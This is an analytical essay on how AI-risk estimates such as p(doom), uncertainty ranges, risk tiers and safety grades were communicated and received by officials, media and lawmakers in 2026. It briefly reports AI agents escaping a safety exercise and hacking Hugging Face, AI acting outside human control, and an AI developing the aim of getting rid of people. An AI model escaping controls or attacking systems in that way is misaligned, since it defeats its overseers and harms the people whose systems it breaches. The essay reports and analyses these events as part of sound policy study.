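| | Figure with a range | Figure with a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range therefore reduced trust very little, while a vague admission of uncertainty reduced it more. A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that describing uncertainty without numbers reduced trust in the information more than giving a range did.

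Van der Bles and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website. Some saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made readers see the figure as slightly less certain but didn't significantly reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians. Adding only "an estimated" had no clear effect on perceived certainty or trust, so the phrase is a poor substitute for a range.

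In one of the online experiments, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a very wide range of 17,000 to 215,000, and trusted the figure about as much as people who saw no range. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish the spread of AI risk estimates. But in another experiment, doubling the width of a range had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Without help, readers might see "5% to 15%" and "0% to 70%" as about equally uncertain.

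The findings on trust are less likely to apply to unprecedented risks than the findings on words. Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the past and present that official statisticians had measured by established methods. A range of 0–70% for an AI catastrophe describes disagreement among people who have no such method. More trust is also not always better. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the figures are unreliable, a sentence that made people trust those figures less would be useful.

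### Coloured categories

Officials often see risks shown as coloured cells in a matrix, for instance green, amber and red. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studied how to communicate evidence, tested whether the colours affect people's choices. In two randomised experiments, people chose which risks to reduce or stated how much they would pay to reduce them. They were biased towards reductions that moved a risk from one colour to another.

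Suppose the line between amber and red is at 10%. Cutting one risk from 11% to 9% turns it from red to amber, while cutting another from 9% to 7% leaves it amber. If the harms are equally bad, both cuts are equally valuable, but the experiments suggest that people would favour the first. The evidence is preliminary. Surprisingly, the bias was strongest in people who were good with numbers, who are also the most likely to use a risk matrix. The Winton Centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

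Shading can also mislead. Participants in an earlier study underestimated the danger from a wildfire when a map showed levels of risk by making the colour more or less transparent. The follow-up, *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025), reports evidence that people take darker areas to be more dangerous. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* compared matrices of different designs with a short paragraph as ways of giving people information about floods, and found that the matrices didn't always do better.

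The bias towards risk reductions that cross a category line probably carries over to AI tiers, because it comes from the categories rather than the hazard. A company might work harder to bring a model down from Critical to High than to make an equal reduction in risk within either tier. That could be reasonable under OpenAI's rules, since a lower tier also means fewer obligations, but the same preference would be a mistake for a government that only wants to reduce harm.

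### What a direct trial would involve

A trial of p(doom) itself could use the design of Friedman and colleagues. All the officials would read the same description of how AI might cause a catastrophe. One group would see no figure, another would see "10%", a third would see "10%" with the event, deadline and conditions spelled out, and a fourth would also see the spread of researchers' answers. The groups would then rate their support for particular policies and for waiting for more information.

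The number of officials needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two groups, each group needs about 16σ²/δ² people, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. In the Air University experiment, σ was about 1.7 points on the seven-point scale. Detecting a difference of 0.81 points, as found in that experiment, would take about 70 officials per group. Detecting the online participants' difference of 0.45 points would take about 230 per group, or 920 across four groups, which is about half the number that Friedman surveyed over eight years. If the true effect were only 0.10 points, as found at the War College, the four groups would need about 18,500 officials in total.

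## What decision-makers have done with the figures

Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from asking officials what they think and watching what they do. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security professionals how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*).

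### The national security survey

The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing the survey. It collected answers between 30 April and 15 July. Of the 111 people who finished, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index and campaigns for tighter limits on AI, funded the work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may include too many people who already consider AI important. A bigger sample can't correct for who agrees to take part, though the foreword suggests that the number of participants guards against bias.

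| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match humans in all domains? | Median best guess 2032; 80% said by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 40% said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said under 1% |
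| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said under 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The institute describes the second question as being about AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Someone who counts a permanent loss of control as doom could use this survey to report a typical p(doom) of 33%, while someone who counts only extinction could report one below 1%. But some participants may have been thinking of a single runaway system, which would be much less serious than humanity losing control of its future.

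The Institute for Security and Technology's own publicity misreported the 33%, which was the median probability respondents gave the scenario. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), turned the figure into a share of people by stating that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". In the institute's interview *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili went further and called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, although at least half of them gave it a chance of 33% or less.

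### Adding a tolerance to an estimate

The idea of asking for a tolerance comes from the physicist Arthur Compton. According to the foreword, in 1942 he had to estimate how likely an atomic explosion was to ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on the planet, and then decide whether the work should continue. To make that decision, he needed both the estimate and a limit above which the odds were too high.

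Suppose Gita and Hugo both estimate a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe. Gita would accept a risk of up to 5% for the benefits of AI, and Hugo would accept up to 0.5%. They disagree about whether to continue developing AI, but their identical estimates don't show this. Their tolerances also show what evidence could change their minds. If a study lowered both estimates to 1%, neither would change position, but if it lowered them to 0.3%, Hugo would agree to continue.

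The survey's most quoted result is that 61% of those who gave a concrete answer to both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for pursuing AI leadership. Only 56 people answered both this way, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. The press release left out this restriction and attributed the view to "a majority of national security experts".

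Even among the 56 participants, it is doubtful that a majority considered the risk too high. Participants chose from ranges, and 16% chose the same range for the risk they estimated and the risk they would accept. Someone who chose 1% to 5% for both might think the risk is 2% and accept 4%. Only 45% definitely considered the risk too high, because their estimate fell in a higher range than their tolerance, and 39% definitely didn't. With 56 people, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points even if the institute had chosen them at random.

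A tolerance also leaves out how much a decision would change the risk. If the United States gave up AI leadership and other countries carried on, the risk might fall only from 3% to 2.5%. Hugo would then face more risk than he accepts under either option, so he would have to compare the options instead of checking each against his limit.

A few dozen professionals cannot set a limit on AI risk for everyone else. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe a risk threshold as the exposure to risk that a society or individual is willing to bear. They note that governments have not agreed on a threshold for AI, and argue that the public should help set one.

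Participants agreed much more readily on rules. Almost all (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% supported a ban on autonomous military action. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that the more urgent question may be which actions to forbid regardless of the odds. Senators can support such a ban without having a p(doom), and in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

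### How the news reported Hubinger's figure

In a September 2026 post, Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, and in a second sentence he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes both sentences in full. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, combines the two. Read literally, the headline means there is a more than 10% chance that AI will be capable of killing everyone, which is a much weaker claim than Hubinger made.

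Other outlets changed the figure or opened without one. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported Hubinger's minimum as an exact estimate and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not stated. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, opened with only the warning that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade".

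Some coverage helped readers judge the number. The BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) presents the figure as something Hubinger "believes". Scribner told readers that no scientific method exists for working out such odds, and listed other people's estimates. But the same article included a chart in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% by 2030. A reader could easily take this as a second estimate of the same risk, twice as high as Hubinger's, although catastrophic harm can fall far short of extinction.

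### The critics

Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that people believe it because of the speaker's reputation, not data. The engineer Jake Gold argued similarly in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that people without technical training hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate, even though nobody has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI.

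Jake Gold also objected that Hubinger graduated only in 2019. This objection is weaker, because more experience in computing would not have given Hubinger any data on human extinction either.

His advice was to warn people and explain how things could go wrong without making up a probability. Coxon had done roughly that, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This wording avoids false precision, but it is compatible with a risk of 1% or 90%, and readers who wanted to know which would have had to ask for a number.

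Harford asked what such forecasts are for, since people make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, as well as to make better decisions. He retold a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought seriously about whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have saved them from a bad strategy. A regulator who knew the true p(doom) would have a similar problem, because the figure doesn't show which disaster to prevent. Harford accepted that preventing extinction deserves a serious conversation, but he doubted that the "ritual exchange" of estimates was a good way to start one.

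Shendruk also complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as the deepfake scam that took nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. The experiments on extinction stories described earlier found no such distraction among the public, but legislators' attention is more limited. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* on 11 September that the House of Representatives planned to meet on only four more days before the November election. Time spent on one AI bill in those four days would have been unavailable for another.

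### What Congress did

Within three days of the posts, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. They hardly used the 10% figure in their public statements, and none of those quoted by Reuters and Solender cited it. Senator Mark Kelly said Washington needed to "wake up", Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session. Solender's article quoted Hubinger's first sentence and left out the second.

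The warnings did not persuade everyone. President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly so that their staff wouldn't have to learn the subject.

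The order of events makes it hard to credit Hubinger's figure with any particular proposal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; Hubinger gives his figure |
| 9 September | Sanders cites Coxon's warning and promises legislation |
| 10 September | News breaks that a separate bipartisan safety bill is gaining support in the Senate |
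| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |

On 9 September, according to Common Dreams, Sanders quoted the admission that AI could threaten humanity's future and continued: "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation". His office had already announced the bill six days earlier, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, although his words suggest that the admission prompted it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), that announcement mentioned a different event, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

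The Senate bill was probably also under way before Hubinger's post. Two days after the post, Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. That would be very fast for a bill begun after the post.

The posts may still have won these bills more support, but nobody could separate the effect of the 10% from that of Coxon's resignation, the posts by other Anthropic employees or the Hugging Face attack. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, adds another influence, an essay that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published within days, calling for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing AI development. A fair test would need similar lawmakers who heard the same warnings without the number, and no such group exists.

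The finished bill uses capability thresholds rather than a probability. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

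### Figures in speeches and hearings

Officials sometimes quote a p(doom). In June 2026, according to Kashmir Reader, Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of 10–20% while complaining that Congress had gone silent on existential risk. This is weak evidence that the estimate influenced him, because he was already alarmed and may have chosen a figure that supported his case. Conversely, a lawmaker might change their mind after seeing "10%" in a headline and never mention it in public.

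Politicians who want to persuade colleagues may find other statements more useful than risk figures. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Amodei as favouring an attempt to slow down on similar terms. Their positions are more informative to someone drafting a law than Amodei's 25%, because they describe a policy the companies might accept.

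Timeline forecasts have also reached Congress. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that companies could automate the whole process of AI research "any year now". In his spoken remarks, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he gave about a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2028, which he called a personal guess.

Less than six weeks later, he and his colleagues said that AI able to replace the best human researchers would likely arrive in 2027. A senator who had planned around the September date would already have needed to revise the plan, though the testimony doesn't show whether any senator had made one. An invitation to testify shows that a committee wanted to hear a forecaster, and some members may have wanted to because they already agreed with him.

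Hinton also briefed senators that month, on 16 September. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) later led with his explanation of how an AI system might develop the aim of getting rid of people while pursuing some other goal. An explanation like this gives a legislator something to investigate, which a figure of 10–20% does not.

### How companies responded to their grades

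Mistral, the French company that came last in the 2026 AI Safety Index, objected that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that open models prevent a handful of companies from deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

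The objection is partly valid. A company can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so it will score badly on any indicator that measures monitoring. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the lack of control is itself dangerous, which is disputed. But Mistral also failed in governance and risk assessment, and a company can protect whistleblowers or test for dangerous abilities whether or not it releases its weights. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which also release open-weight models, both scored higher than Mistral.

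Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said that five of the nine companies had answered it, after very little interest at first, and took this as a sign that they care. They may well care about their grades, but answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company can raise its score by answering without making any model safer. Tegmark also has an interest in the index being influential.

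On a more important measure, companies got worse. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The index evidently didn't prevent this, although it may have made the changes more embarrassing. No company appears to have said publicly that it changed a safety practice to get a better grade. The closest case is G42. SaferAI helped write its safety framework before ranking it third, but that shows the effect of advice more than of a score.

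Companies with poor grades can also easily dismiss them as the opinion of campaigners. Axios notes that several members of the panel, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. This doesn't make the grades wrong.

### Two parallels from outside AI

Governments have longer experience with other simple risk labels and rankings. Two cases are useful parallels, though neither is evidence about AI itself.

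The United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in March 2002, with five levels from green for low risk to red for severe. In nine years, the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and most changes were between yellow and orange. The public often got little explanation of the threat or of what to do about it. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat, suggest precautions and have an expiry date.

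When the US terror alert level rose to orange, police in Washington, DC, put more officers on the streets. *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Klick and Tabarrok, 2005) found that crime in the city fell by about 7% on those days. The public learned very little from the label, but it had consequences where an agency had decided in advance how to respond to it. AI companies' risk tiers rely on the same kind of advance decision.

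The second parallel is the World Bank's *Doing Business* project, which began in 2003 and soon ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, aimed for the top 50, and India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. *The Power of Ranking* (Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, 2019) found that governments responded to being ranked in public and chose reforms strategically to improve their positions.

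Better positions in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking did not always mean better conditions for business. The project measured India only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform in those two cities alone could raise the country's rank. The ranking's influence also put pressure on the people who calculated it. The World Bank discontinued the project in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries. An outside law firm concluded that senior bank officials had pressed staff to improve China's position.

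Both cases allow firmer conclusions about cause than the events of September 2026. The alert level rose and fell several times, so Klick and Tabarrok could compare many days at orange with many at yellow in the same city. *Doing Business* covered well over a hundred countries for more than a decade, so researchers could track how governments behaved as the rankings changed. Hubinger's figure appeared once, in the same week as several other warnings, so its effect is harder to separate from theirs.

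The AI Safety Index could eventually support a similar study, because it covers several companies and comes out repeatedly. Researchers could check whether companies improve faster on the indicators the index counts than on comparable practices it ignores. If they did, the index would probably be changing behaviour, though not necessarily making AI safer. Investors and heads of government gave the *Doing Business* ranking influence, and an AI grade will have much less unless customers, insurers or regulators start to use it. The World Bank has replaced *Doing Business* with *Business Ready*, which has separate scores for different areas and no overall ranking.
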